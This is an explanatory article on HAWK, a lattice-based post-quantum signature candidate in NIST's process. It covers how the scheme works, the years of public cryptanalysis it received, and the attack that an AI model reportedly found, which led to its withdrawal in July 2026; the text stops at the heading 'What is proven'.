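# The withdrawal of HAWK from NIST's post-quantum signature process after an AI-found attack

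## What is HAWK, and what was it a candidate for?

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack largely by itself. The attack reduces the strength of a HAWK key to roughly what cryptographers had expected from a key half its size. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

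The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets cryptographic standards, had been evaluating HAWK since June 2023. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), nobody had deployed it, so no software had to change when it was withdrawn.

### Signatures and the quantum threat

A digital signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature is evidence that the keyholder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Web browsers use signatures to check that they have reached the genuine site when they open a secure page, and phones and laptops use them to check updates before installing them.

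An attacker can defeat a signature scheme by forgery, which means producing a valid signature on a message that the keyholder never signed. Key recovery is worse, because the attacker uses the public key to compute a secret key that works as well as the original, which lets them sign any message.

To prevent this, designers build each scheme on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. ECDSA, which secures much of the web, relies on a problem about points on an elliptic curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would solve both problems quickly on a large quantum computer. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer big enough to run it against real keys. But replacing the cryptography in the world's devices takes many years, so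 researchers are already working on post-quantum schemes, which should stay secure even against an attacker with such a machine.

NIST opened its public search for post-quantum algorithms in December 2016 and, after three rounds of evaluation, announced four winners in July 2022 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). One of them, ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a shared secret key. The other three are signature schemes: ML-DSA (formerly Dilithium), FN-DSA (Falcon) and SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+). NIST released final standards for ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA on 13 August 2024 and encouraged administrators to start switching to them as soon as possible (NIST, 2024).

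FN-DSA has taken longer. In September 2025, Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* described the draft standard as "basically written" and awaiting approval. In August 2026, NIST had still not published a draft for comment, according to wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*.

US federal agencies must use NIST's cryptographic standards, and NIST notes that many other governments and international standards bodies adopt them too. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to moving to post-quantum cryptography. Under that plan, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

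### Why NIST wanted more signatures

Of the four algorithms NIST chose in 2022, only SLH-DSA does not use structured lattices, a family of mathematical objects described below. A single breakthrough against structured lattices could therefore weaken ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA together. NIST was still studying several candidates of other kinds for key agreement, but none for signatures.

In September 2022, NIST opened its additional-signatures process with a new call for signature schemes only. It was mainly interested in general-purpose schemes that do not use structured lattices, and also in schemes with short signatures and fast verification. Lattice schemes could enter, but according to NIST's project page, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022), they had to "significantly outperform" Dilithium and Falcon in relevant applications "and/or" offer substantial additional security properties. In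 its announcement of the call, NIST (2022) wrote "and" instead of "and/or", which would be a stricter requirement. Under either wording, HAWK, a lattice scheme, was the kind of entry NIST least needed, and it had to justify its inclusion by its performance.

Teams had sent in 50 submissions by the deadline of 1 June 2023, and in July NIST accepted 40 of them. At that stage NIST checked only that each submission was complete, with a written specification, working code, test data and statements about intellectual property. The evaluation of security and other qualities came afterwards, in public. NIST posts the specifications, anyone may try to break them, and researchers report and discuss results on a public mailing list, the pqc-forum. At the end of each round NIST decides which schemes remain under consideration, giving most weight to security, then to cost and performance, and then to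 practical qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. Teams whose schemes remain may submit revised versions, which NIST calls "tweaks".

On 24 October 2024 NIST cut the field to 14 schemes. HAWK was the only one of the seven first-round lattice schemes to reach the second round. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST kept it "because of its strong performance", but they warn that its security arguments used elements that researchers had studied less than those behind Falcon. NIST encouraged the community to examine these elements more deeply.

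HAWK was still among the nine schemes when the third round began on 14 May 2026. NIST expected the round to last about two years (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026), but HAWK was withdrawn after eleven weeks.

### Lattices, and a puzzle in two dimensions

A lattice is a regular grid of points. The simplest example in the plane is the set of all points with whole-number coordinates, like the crossings on squared paper. A basis is a set of vectors whose whole-number multiples can be added and subtracted to reach every point of the lattice. The obvious basis for squared paper is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (2, 1) and (1, 1) also work, because subtracting the second vector from the first gives (1, 0), and subtracting (1, 0) from the second gives (0, 1). Every lattice of two or more dimensions has infinitely many bases. Some consist of short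 vectors at or near right angles, and others of long vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

Now suppose that the pair (2, 1) and (1, 1) is somebody's secret. Write the two vectors as the columns of a matrix B, and multiply B by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) to get a second matrix, Q:

```
B = ( 2  1 )        Q = BᵀB = ( 5  3 )
    ( 1  1 )                  ( 3  2 )
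```

Q is the Gram matrix of the basis, the table of inner products of the basis vectors. The 5 is the squared length of (2, 1), since 2² + 1² = 5, and the 2 is the squared length of (1, 1). The 3 is the inner product of the two vectors. Together with their lengths, it determines the angle between them, about 18 degrees. Q therefore determines the shape of the basis completely but not its orientation, because rotating both vectors through the same angle leaves Q unchanged.

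Recovering the orientation is an instance of the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP): given two lattices that differ only by a rotation, find the rotation. *Hawk*, the 2022 paper by Ducas, Postlethwaite and colleagues that introduced the scheme, also states the problem without rotations: given two Gram matrices Q and Q′ of the same lattice, find a whole-number matrix U, with a whole-number inverse, such that UᵀQU = Q′. In the example, Q′ is the Gram matrix of the obvious basis (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

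In two dimensions a pencil is enough. Take any pair of whole numbers (x, y). The secret matrix B would send it to some point on the squared paper, and Q alone gives the squared distance of that point from the origin:

5x² + 6xy + 2y²

This is the squared length of (x, y) "under Q". The shortest nonzero vectors on squared paper have length 1, so the attacker looks for whole numbers that make the expression equal to 1. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

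(3x + 2y)² + x² = 2

Two whole-number squares add up to 2 only if each of them is 1. Hence x is 1 or −1, and 3x + 2y is 1 or −1. That leaves four solutions: (1, −1), (−1, 2) and the negatives of these two. Write (1, −1) and (−1, 2) as the columns of a matrix and the result is

```
(  1  −1 )
( −1   2 )
```

which is the inverse of B. Inverting it gives back the secret. An attacker who took the solutions in another order, or with other signs, would end up with a slightly different matrix, but it would have the same Gram matrix and would sign just as well.

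The attacker has solved the isomorphism problem here by finding the shortest nonzero vectors of a lattice. This task is called the shortest vector problem (SVP), and its difficulty depends mainly on the dimension. In the version of HAWK meant for ordinary use, the lattice has 1,024 dimensions. An attacker who tried only the values −1, 0 and 1 in each position would face 3^1024 combinations, a number with 489 digits, and the right answer may well contain larger values. The rearrangement into two squares doesn't help either, because with 1,024 unknowns it leaves far too many cases to check.

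Serious attackers instead use lattice reduction, a family of methods that improve a bad basis step by step. At each step, the attacker takes a lower-dimensional block of the lattice, solves the shortest vector problem inside it, and uses the answer to shorten the whole basis. The dimension of these blocks is called the blocksize. Small blocks take little computation but improve the basis only a little, and recovering a secret key requires blocks above a certain size. The computation needed to solve a block grows exponentially with its dimension, so the necessary blocksize largely determines how much computation the attack takes. If an attack with blocksize β takes about 2^(cβ) operations for some constant c, then halving β reduces the number of operations to its square root.

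Cryptographers measure the work needed for an attack in bits of security. A scheme has b bits of security when the best known attack takes about 2^b operations, so each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A thousand computers that each perform a billion operations per second would complete 2^64 operations in about seven months, which is feasible for a determined attacker. The same machines would need about 10^19 years for 2^128. Because the figure is based on the best published attack, a better attack can suddenly lower it.

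### How HAWK signs

HAWK is a scaled-up version of this puzzle. Léo Ducas and Wessel van Woerden had proposed the lattice isomorphism problem as a foundation for cryptography, mostly in theoretical terms. In the 2022 paper, they worked with Eamonn Postlethwaite and Ludo Pulles to turn the idea into a practical scheme. The version submitted to NIST listed six more contributors: Joppe Bos, Olivier Bronchain, Serge Fehr, Yu-Hsuan Huang, Thomas Pornin and Thomas Prest. The ten worked at the Dutch research centre CWI, Leiden University, an institute in Bordeaux and three companies, NXP Semiconductors, NCC Group and PQShield. HAWK's name alludes to Falcon, whose code the first implementation partly reused.

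The secret key in HAWK is a basis B of the whole-number grid, with fairly small entries, and the public key is its Gram matrix Q. The toy key from the example shows how signing works. The signer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed-length string of zeros and ones. Suppose this string is h = (1, 0). Multiplying it by B gives (2, 1). The signer keeps only the pattern of even and odd entries, here (even, odd), and chooses a short vector with the same pattern, for instance x = (0, 1). Multiplying x by the inverse of B gives w = (−1, 2). The signature is s = (h − w)/2 = (1, −1).

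To check the signature, the verifier hashes the message again to get h, computes h − 2s = (−1, 2), and measures this vector under Q. Its squared length is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, so the signature passes if the scheme accepts squared lengths up to 2. A forger without the secret key who tries s = (0, 0) gets the vector (1, 0), which fails because its squared length under Q is 5. The forger will soon find a shorter vector in two dimensions, but in 1,024 dimensions, finding one that is short enough is again a hard lattice problem.

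In the real scheme, the signer also mixes a fresh random value into the hash and picks x at random from a bell-shaped distribution over the whole numbers with the right pattern of even and odd. Without this randomness, a large collection of signatures might gradually reveal the secret basis, as happened with an older lattice scheme, NTRUSign. Its signatures leaked the Gram matrix of the secret key, along with stronger information that attackers used to break the scheme. HAWK publishes its Gram matrix deliberately, and Ducas and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that nobody had broken NTRUSign using the Gram matrix alone.

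HAWK's main practical attraction is how it makes that random choice. A Falcon signer also draws random points from a bell-shaped distribution, but over a more complicated lattice, which requires high-precision floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers). Small chips often lack the hardware for this, and it is difficult to program without leaking secrets through timing or power use. HAWK draws its points from a whole-number grid, where each coordinate is independent of the others and is either even or odd, so two small precomputed tables are enough and the scheme needs only integer arithmetic. In tests by Ducas and colleagues, HAWK signed about four times as fast as Falcon on a desktop processor, and about fifteen times as fast when neither scheme could use floating-point hardware.

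### Small keys, newer assumptions

A plain Gram matrix for 1,024 dimensions would be much too big for a public key, because even after allowing for its symmetry it has over half a million entries to store. HAWK avoids this by building its matrices out of polynomials, in a number system where Xⁿ equals −1. Multiplying by X in this system moves every coefficient one place along and brings the last one back to the front with its sign changed, so a single row of n coefficients can stand for a whole n-by-n block of the matrix.

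The secret basis becomes a two-by-two matrix of polynomials f, g, F and G that satisfy fG − gF = 1. The toy matrix B meets the same condition, since 2·1 − 1·1 = 1. For n = 512, the public key can be stored as 768 numbers, which fit into 1,024 bytes. Cryptographers call a lattice with this structure a module lattice, and the isomorphism problem for such lattices module-LIP.

This kind of structure makes a scheme compact, but it may also help an attacker. Ducas and colleagues knew that when the scheme uses a single polynomial, an existing algorithm solves the isomorphism problem efficiently on an ordinary computer. They chose the next smallest option, the two-by-two arrangement, for which no such algorithm was known.

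Signatures are short because the signer sends only half of the vector s, and the verifier reconstructs the other half from the public key. At the ordinary security level, a signature is 555 bytes. The designers state on the Hawk website that signing or verifying takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on an average desktop PC, and that the scheme needs 14 kilobytes of memory. Signature size matters most on slow hardware. Bo Lin, in the pqc-forum thread *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (2026), pointed out that some smart-card readers run at 9.6 kilobits per second and accept at most 256 bytes at a time. A HAWK signature would have to be sent in three parts, which would take about half a second.

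HAWK's security case was less settled than its engineering. In the specification, *HAWK*, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) rest it on two problems whose use in cryptography they describe as new or relatively new. Recovering the secret key from the public key means solving module-LIP. Forging a signature means solving the "one more shortest vector problem", in which the attacker is given short vectors and must produce a new one.

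They also say that their mathematical reductions, which show that a successful forger could also solve the second problem, were meant to give confidence in the design. Confidence in the key sizes had to come from cryptanalysis, which meant running the best known attacks on small cases and extrapolating. Ducas and colleagues had proved a stronger guarantee for key recovery, but it holds only for larger keys than HAWK uses, and they made what they called "more aggressive choices". No theorem therefore established how many bits of security a given HAWK key provided. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas describes the aim as exploring "a completely new direction in lattice-based cryptography", and the university adds that the team pushed for maximum efficiency knowing that this carried a risk.

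### The three parameter sets

HAWK came in three sizes, each named after the number of coefficients in its polynomials. The lattice dimension is twice that number. NIST sorts schemes into five security levels, and the designers aimed the middle size at the lowest level and the largest size at the highest.

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Challenge for attackers | Use at NIST level I | Use at NIST level V |
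| Lattice dimension | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Intended security | 64 bits | 128 bits | 256 bits |
| Secret key | 96 bytes | 184 bytes | 360 bytes |
| Public key | 450 bytes | 1,024 bytes | 2,440 bytes |
| Signature | 249 bytes | 555 bytes | 1,221 bytes |

HAWK-512 was for everyday use, and HAWK-1024 was for users who want a much larger security margin. The designers included HAWK-256 only as a target for attacks, since its security of about 64 bits was too weak to submit to NIST as a working scheme. It was small enough that a good new attack might succeed in practice, but large enough that existing attacks would not succeed at once. Bos and colleagues wrote that a forgery or a recovered key at that size "would provide interesting data".

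## What had expert review found before July 2026?

Cryptographers had been able to study HAWK for a little over three and a half years by the day Anthropic published its attack. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, dates the designers' conference paper on the scheme to 8 December 2022. The designers submitted HAWK to NIST by 1 June 2023, and Alagic and colleagues record that NIST opened the public comment period that July. The two completed rounds ran until 14 May 2026, nearly three years later, though Anthropic describes HAWK as having survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

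In that time nobody demonstrated a faster way to recover a HAWK key than the attack the designers had started from. The attacker writes the public key out as one large Gram matrix and runs ordinary lattice reduction on it, without using the polynomials. Mureau and Pellet-Mary, in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*, describe this as "forgetting about the module structure". Ducas had proved that blocks of about half the lattice's dimension are always enough to recover a disguised integer lattice, which means a blocksize of 513 for HAWK-512. The designers' own estimates were somewhat lower, at 211 for HAWK-256, 452 for HAWK-512 and 940 for HAWK-1024, according to *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the paper by Straznickas and Weis that describes Anthropic's attack.

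Much of the review therefore went into one question: could an attacker profit from the polynomial structure that the best attack threw away?

### Attacks on other number systems

HAWK's polynomials belong to a number system defined by the equation Xⁿ = −1, where n is even. This equation has no real solutions, because an even power of a real number is never negative, so mathematicians call the system totally complex. The isomorphism problem turned out to be easy in totally real systems, where every solution of the defining equation is real.

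The toy key from the previous section gives an idea of why, since ordinary whole numbers are a totally real system. The top left entry of the public matrix Q was 5, the squared length of the secret vector (2, 1). Apart from changes of order and sign, the only way to write 5 as a sum of two whole-number squares is 2² + 1², so anyone who sees the 5 can guess the first column of the secret matrix.

Guilhem Mureau, Alice Pellet-Mary, Heorhii Pliatsok and Alexandre Wallet developed this idea into an algorithm for totally real systems, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2024. Its speed depended on unproved assumptions about numbers. Later that year Luo, Jiang and colleagues removed those assumptions in *Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP with Symplectic Automorphisms*, which gave a method proven to be fast for every totally real system. In *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP*, Allombert,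 Pellet-Mary and Wessel van Woerden, one of HAWK's designers, then covered the systems in between, showing that one real solution of the defining equation is enough.

HAWK's equation has no real solution, so none of these attacks applied to it. In HAWK, each complex quantity contributes two squares, so the attacker has to write a known number as a sum of four squares instead of two, which leaves far more candidates. For example, counting order and sign, 101 is a sum of two whole-number squares in 8 ways and a sum of four in 816. Chevignard and Mureau (2025) studied HAWK's four-square equation in *Ideally HAWKward*. They concluded that an attacker would in all likelihood have to search an infeasibly large set, which ruled out a straightforward adaptation of the 2024 method but not a cleverer one.

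Another line of work did apply to HAWK itself. By July 2024 Chevignard, Mureau and colleagues (2025), in *A reduction from Hawk to the principal ideal problem in a quaternion algebra*, had proved that recovering a HAWK key is no harder than a certain problem about quaternions. Quaternions are numbers with several imaginary units, and the order in which they are multiplied matters. For example, i times j is the negative of j times i. In a principal ideal problem, somebody picks a secret element and publishes the set of all its multiples, and the attacker has to find the secret or an equivalent one. For whole numbers this is trivial, because anyone can see that the set …, −6, 0, 6, 12, … consists of the multiples of 6. In the version that matters for HAWK, the attacker also knows the secret's norm, a measure of its size. A 2002 algorithm by Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo solves this version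 for the number systems that would arise if HAWK used a single polynomial.

Nobody knew a fast way to solve the quaternion problem. According to Mureau and Pellet-Mary, the best known algorithm still had to solve a shortest vector problem in the full dimension of HAWK's lattice. In their slides for Eurocrypt in May 2025, Chevignard and colleagues wrote "Does not break Hawk!" beside both their own result and the 2024 attack. But they had given attackers a new target, because a fast solution to the quaternion problem would have broken HAWK completely.

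Some evidence favored HAWK. In February 2025, van Gent (2025) examined the genus, an easily computed property that many different lattices can share. He calculated a lower bound on the number of module lattices with the same genus as HAWK's, and it was so large that an attack using the genus alone seemed infeasible.

Guerreau and Rossi (2024) were the first to study what HAWK's power consumption on real devices might reveal about the key. They focused on the step that picks random points, because the corresponding step in Falcon is highly vulnerable. Bos and colleagues report that the pair succeeded with several attacks on HAWK's reference code, then found low-overhead countermeasures that stopped those attacks, but without a proof of protection. The attacks exploited the implementation and did not affect the underlying mathematics.

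### A broken assumption and its repair

The most consequential finding of 2024 concerned forgery. The designers had based HAWK's resistance to forgery on the "one more shortest vector problem", or omSVP, a game in which the attacker collects short vectors and wins by producing a new one. Some new vectors take no effort to find, because changing the sign of a short vector or multiplying it by X does not change its length. The designers listed these transformations as trivial and did not count the results as wins.

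Luo and colleagues found a transformation that was missing from the list. On squared paper it is a quarter turn, which maps the grid onto itself. Someone who sees only the toy public key Q does not know how the secret basis is oriented, but can still work out what a quarter turn does to any vector. The entries of the required matrix come straight from Q:

```
Q = ( 5  3 )        quarter turn = (  3   2 )
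    ( 3  2 )                       ( −5  −3 )
```

The toy signature in the previous section produced the short vector (−1, 2). Without the secret key, an attacker can multiply it by this matrix to get another short vector, (1, −1), which also has squared length 1 under Q.

In HAWK the formula is nearly the same, but it also involves complex conjugation, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part of a number. The transformation is therefore a symmetry of the plain lattice but does not preserve the polynomial structure. Luo and colleagues call it a "weak" symplectic automorphism. In a totally real system conjugation changes nothing, so the transformation preserves the polynomial structure too, which let them solve the isomorphism problem there.

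For HAWK, the weak version was enough to win the omSVP game every time, but not to forge a signature. The designers had proved that a forger could win the game, but they knew of no way to turn a win into a forgery. Once anybody could win, their proof no longer gave evidence that forgery was hard, although forgery had not become easier. Luo and colleagues stressed this and suggested a simple repair, which was to add the new transformation to the trivial list.

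The designers revised their stated assumptions in version 1.1 of the specification, dated 5 February 2025. They recalculated the proof and found it essentially as strong as before. The changelog lists no change to the keys, the parameter sizes or the way HAWK signs, so the discovery altered only the stated assumptions. The designers added that the approach taken by Luo and colleagues needed fuller study.

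Even the amended assumption gave limited support. Bos and colleagues acknowledge that at HAWK's key sizes, the version of omSVP their proof produces "can be efficiently solved". Avoiding this would have required larger keys, which they chose not to use.

The same specification lists two ways to solve module-LIP for a system like HAWK's. One is to solve the quaternion problem. The other comes from Luo and colleagues, who had shown that an attacker who could compute the full-strength version of their symmetry from the public key could quickly recover the secret key. They wrote that finding this symmetry did not seem easy.

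### Van Gent and Pulles on hidden symmetries

In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, both at CWI in Amsterdam, examined whether the designers might have overlooked more than one symmetry. Pulles was himself one of HAWK's designers, and the two thanked Ducas for discussing how hard the resulting lattice problems would be in practice.

Any reordering of the coordinates or change of their signs maps the whole-number grid onto itself. Combining these gives the grid's symmetries, also called automorphisms. In the 1,024 dimensions of HAWK-512, there are 2^1024 × 1,024! of them, a number with 2,948 digits. Anyone with the secret key can express any of these symmetries in terms of the public key. Without the secret key, researchers knew how to compute only 2,048 of them, which were the multiplications by powers of X and those same multiplications combined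 with the transformation that Luo and colleagues had found. Van Gent and Pulles call these 2,048 automorphisms trivial and the rest nontrivial.

A further automorphism would obviously let an attacker win the omSVP game again. Van Gent and Pulles proved that it would also help the attacker recover the secret key, which would be much more damaging.

In the squared-paper example, the trivial symmetries are the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The first moves nothing, and the other three move every point except the origin. Reflection in the diagonal, which swaps the two coordinates, is a nontrivial symmetry that leaves the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on in place. These points form a one-dimensional lattice inside the two-dimensional one. Its shortest vector has length √2, only slightly longer than the shortest vectors of the grid.

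Van Gent and Pulles showed that something similar happens in every dimension HAWK can use. An attacker who has any nontrivial automorphism can quickly compute a lattice of at most half the original dimension that contains a vector no longer than √2. One such vector is enough to reconstruct a working secret key. Searching this smaller lattice requires blocks of about a quarter of the original dimension instead of half. By this rule, the blocksize for HAWK-512 would fall from about 512 to 257. The security would also halve, from the intended 128 bits to about 64.

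The smaller lattice provably exists, but the blocksize needed to search it is an estimate based on standard rules of thumb, which earlier experiments had confirmed for the full lattice. Van Gent and Pulles could not test the complete attack on a real key because it needed an automorphism that nobody had.

Half the dimension is also the worst case for the attacker. If the automorphism were chosen at random from the full set, the same argument would usually leave a lattice whose dimension is only about the logarithm of the original, or about seven for HAWK-512. A lattice that small would be no obstacle. Van Gent and Pulles thought it unreasonable to expect this, because an automorphism that somebody found would probably be highly structured, like the one from 2024.

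They thought their theorem supported HAWK. If nontrivial automorphisms were easy to find, module-LIP would be much easier than cryptographers believed. But years of work had not produced a better attack on module-LIP in HAWK's number system, so such automorphisms were probably hard to find. In that case, the amended list of trivial transformations was complete, and the omSVP assumption would not need another correction of the same kind. The abstract says that the work "does not affect the security of HAWK", although it "opens up a new attack avenue".

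This argument is only as strong as the belief that module-LIP is hard. The paper called the theorem evidence that nontrivial automorphisms are hard to compute, but added that it might "just as well" mean that module-LIP was easier than people assumed. The theorem links the difficulty of the two problems without showing that either is hard. Nobody had found further automorphisms, but the paper had no proof that they were hard to find.

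Van Gent and Pulles posted a preprint on 22 May 2025 and published the paper in a journal of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Pulles presented the result at NIST's conference on post-quantum standards on 26 September. Their analysis of how much a single new automorphism would help an attacker had been public for fourteen months when Anthropic's model supplied the first one in July 2026.

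### NIST's assessment in May 2026

Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026) explained NIST's choice of third-round candidates in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*. HAWK advanced because of its strong performance and because it needs only integer arithmetic, much the same reasons as in 2024. Moody and colleagues also knew about the attacks on other number systems, but wrote that those techniques "currently appear inapplicable to the complex cyclotomic number fields utilized by HAWK" (quoted in Straznickas and Weis). Cyclotomic number fields are number systems built from a number that gives 1 when raised to some power.

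That judgment matched the published evidence, but NIST did not treat it as final. It asked for more analysis of HAWK's assumptions, "particularly the smLIP problem within the specific structure of cyclotomic number fields". In smLIP, the search version of module-LIP, the attacker must find the rotation. NIST's 2024 request had also covered omSVP, but this one singled out smLIP in the number system HAWK uses. Key recovery depends on that problem, and Anthropic's attack concerned it.

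The report also stated that a "primary challenge" for HAWK and the elliptic-curve candidate SQIsign was reaching a fuller understanding of their "relatively novel security assumptions". In the pqc-forum thread that began with NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson inferred from this wording that NIST was mainly considering a different family of candidates for standardization without a further round. Daniel Apon read it to mean that the research community would have to do the work of understanding HAWK's assumptions, and that NIST would then adjudicate.

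### June and July 2026

The first new result of the third round concerned an extra security claim. Ordinary security against forgery assumes that the public key was generated honestly. Some applications also need protection against signers who create malicious keys, for instance to make one signature valid for two messages and later deny having signed one of them. Cryptographers group several such protections as BUFF ("Beyond UnForgeability Features"). In 2023, HAWK's designers expected implementers who wanted these protections to add a short hash to each signature. After a paper at the PQCrypto conference in 2024 argued that HAWK already had them, the designers wrote in version 1.1 that it achieved them "as is", with a caveat about one property.

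Quang Dao refuted the claim on 21 June in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (2026). HAWK's verification code hardly checks whether a public key is sensible, and Dao constructed degenerate keys under which an all-zero signature passes for practically any message. The toy scheme has the same weakness. Under the honest key Q, the all-zero signature failed because the vector (1, 0) had squared length 5, above the limit of 2. If a dishonest signer instead registers the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a two-bit hash has squared length at most 2, so the all-zero signature always passes.

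Dao used such keys to break three of the BUFF properties, and traced the error to four gaps in the 2024 proofs. Three of the gaps came from assuming that a key chosen by an attacker would behave like an honestly generated one. Owners of honest keys were not at risk, because HAWK's key generation would have rejected the weak keys. Making the verifier enforce key generation's lower bound on length would have repaired one of the properties for some keys, but Dao did not claim that it would restore the rest. The mistake went uncorrected for two years in a published proof, and HAWK's designers had relied on that proof to strengthen a claim in their specification.

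Four days later, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger claim in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK: a Guessing Game*. They described an algorithm that would recover a HAWK secret key in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. If they were right, larger keys would not have saved HAWK, because the attacker's work would grow only moderately with key size.

Their method started from the quaternion problem of Chevignard and colleagues, which is hard in general but unusually easy in some instances. The attacker disguises the public key in a new random way, checks whether the resulting quaternion problem is an easy one, and tries again if not. The running time depends on the number of attempts, which they estimated using four heuristics, meaning plausible but unproved assumptions. They had not tested these experimentally and stated that they did not claim HAWK was broken.

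Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, tried to build the attack with the help of two AI models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. By his account this took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. He worked step by step, checking each part against unit tests and a miniature version of HAWK. He then measured how often a guess succeeded for polynomials with 8 and with 16 coefficients, compared with 512 in HAWK-512:

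| Coefficients (n) | Guesses tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,467 | 17 |
| 16 | 51 | 0 |

The zero in the second row is weak evidence by itself. If the success rate had stayed at the 0.7 percent seen for n = 8, the chance of no success in 51 attempts would still have been about 70 percent. Saarinen found stronger evidence in the cause of the failures. At one point the algorithm needs an ideal, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the number system, to consist of the multiples of a single element. Under the fourth heuristic, the chance of this is roughly one in n. Saarinen's measurements indicated that the number of competing possibilities grows exponentially, much faster than n.

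On 30 June, five days after posting their paper, Nelson and colleagues conceded that they had left fractional ideals, "of which there are many", out of their count, and that the algorithm appeared to take more than polynomial time. They also reported that independent experiments had confirmed the other three heuristics. On 5 July, Saarinen (2026) published the full analysis in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time*, including a machine-checked proof that the attack takes more than polynomial time if certain explicit assumptions hold. He judged the attack unlikely to threaten HAWK in its present form.

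In a message to the pqc-forum on 30 July, which Saarinen reproduces, Cong Ling, who co-wrote the Guessing Game paper, said the same group had presented a method at Eurocrypt 2026 for halving the dimension of a related quaternion problem. Ling wrote that this "potentially implies" that HAWK key recovery reduces to a shortest vector problem in half the dimension of HAWK's lattice. Ling made this connection to HAWK only after Anthropic's announcement, and the wording is cautious, so it is hard to say how close the group had been to a working attack.

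Ducas also told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks "came very close", but he didn't say which. Looking back, Van Gent believed that his own work with Pulles had been missing only one modest step.

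## What does the attack do, and how much weaker does it make HAWK?

Van Gent and Pulles had shown what an attacker could do with one more automorphism of HAWK's lattice, but nobody knew how to get one from a public key. Straznickas and Weis describe a way that works on every HAWK key and needs only ordinary computers. The attacker then has to solve shortest vector problems in about half the dimension that HAWK's designers had assumed.

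### A symmetry in plain view

On squared paper, the missing automorphism corresponds to a reflection that keeps the first coordinate of every point and changes the sign of the second. In the toy example, the keyholder can work out what this reflection looks like in the coordinates of the public key:

```
reflection = (  3   2 )
             ( −4  −3 )
```

This matrix reveals the secret. It leaves only the multiples of (1, −1) in place and sends only the multiples of (−1, 2) to their negatives, and those two vectors solved the original puzzle. An attacker who obtained the reflection could find each vector separately by searching along a line instead of across the plane.

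In HAWK, a symmetry of this kind comes from the number system. Replacing X with −X in a polynomial changes the sign of every odd-power term, so 3 + 2X + 5X² + 7X³ becomes 3 − 2X + 5X² − 7X³. Lengths stay the same because they depend only on the squares of the coefficients. Changing the signs in two polynomials and then multiplying them also gives the same result as multiplying first and changing the signs afterwards.

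That second property helps the attacker. Changing the signs in a HAWK public key produces another public key of the same kind, whose secret key is the original secret with the signs changed in the same way. The attacker knows neither secret, but has both public keys and knows how the secrets are related. The matrix that links the secrets supplies the missing automorphism. Straznickas and Weis found conditions on this matrix that involve only the two public keys.

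The matrix has four polynomial entries, which for HAWK-512 means 2,048 unknown whole numbers. The solutions to the conditions form a lattice of 512 dimensions, half as many as HAWK's own lattice. The matrix the attacker wants is one of this smaller lattice's shortest vectors. This holds however the secret was chosen, so the attack applies to all HAWK keys.

Earlier work relied on a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which replaces X with its inverse. Straznickas and Weis know of no previous attack on module-LIP that used any other symmetry of the number system. They calculate that conjugation would also have helped in their construction, but less. For HAWK-512, it gives a lattice of 768 dimensions, and they estimate that the blocksize would fall to about 72 percent of its old value, which would still have beaten the best known attack.

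### From the symmetry to a working key

The remaining steps use published methods. The attacker first has to find the shortest vectors of the new 512-dimensional lattice. Ducas's block method does this for a disguised whole-number grid. The new lattice differs slightly from such a grid because, in suitable coordinates, 257 of its basic directions have length 1 and the other 255 have length √2. Ducas's proof does not cover this shape, so Straznickas and Weis wrote a new one, adapting work by Bambury and Nguyen. The method needed almost no change, and it has to solve the shortest vector problem only in dimension 257.

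The attacker can then follow Van Gent and Pulles by searching the 512-dimensional lattice of points that the automorphism leaves in place. Van Gent and Pulles could only estimate how much computation this search would take, because they did not know the smaller lattice's exact structure. For this automorphism, the smaller lattice is a whole-number grid, so Ducas's method applies directly. It again involves problems in dimension 257, so using the automorphism takes about as much computation as finding it.

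The automorphism is as highly structured as Van Gent and Pulles expected, and it leaves the lattice they described as the worst case for the attacker.

Saarinen said in August 2026 that "most ingredients were well known to the HAWK Team". Two team members, Ducas and Pulles, had helped create the methods used in these later steps. The main new contribution was a way to compute the automorphism from the public key.

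### What is proven

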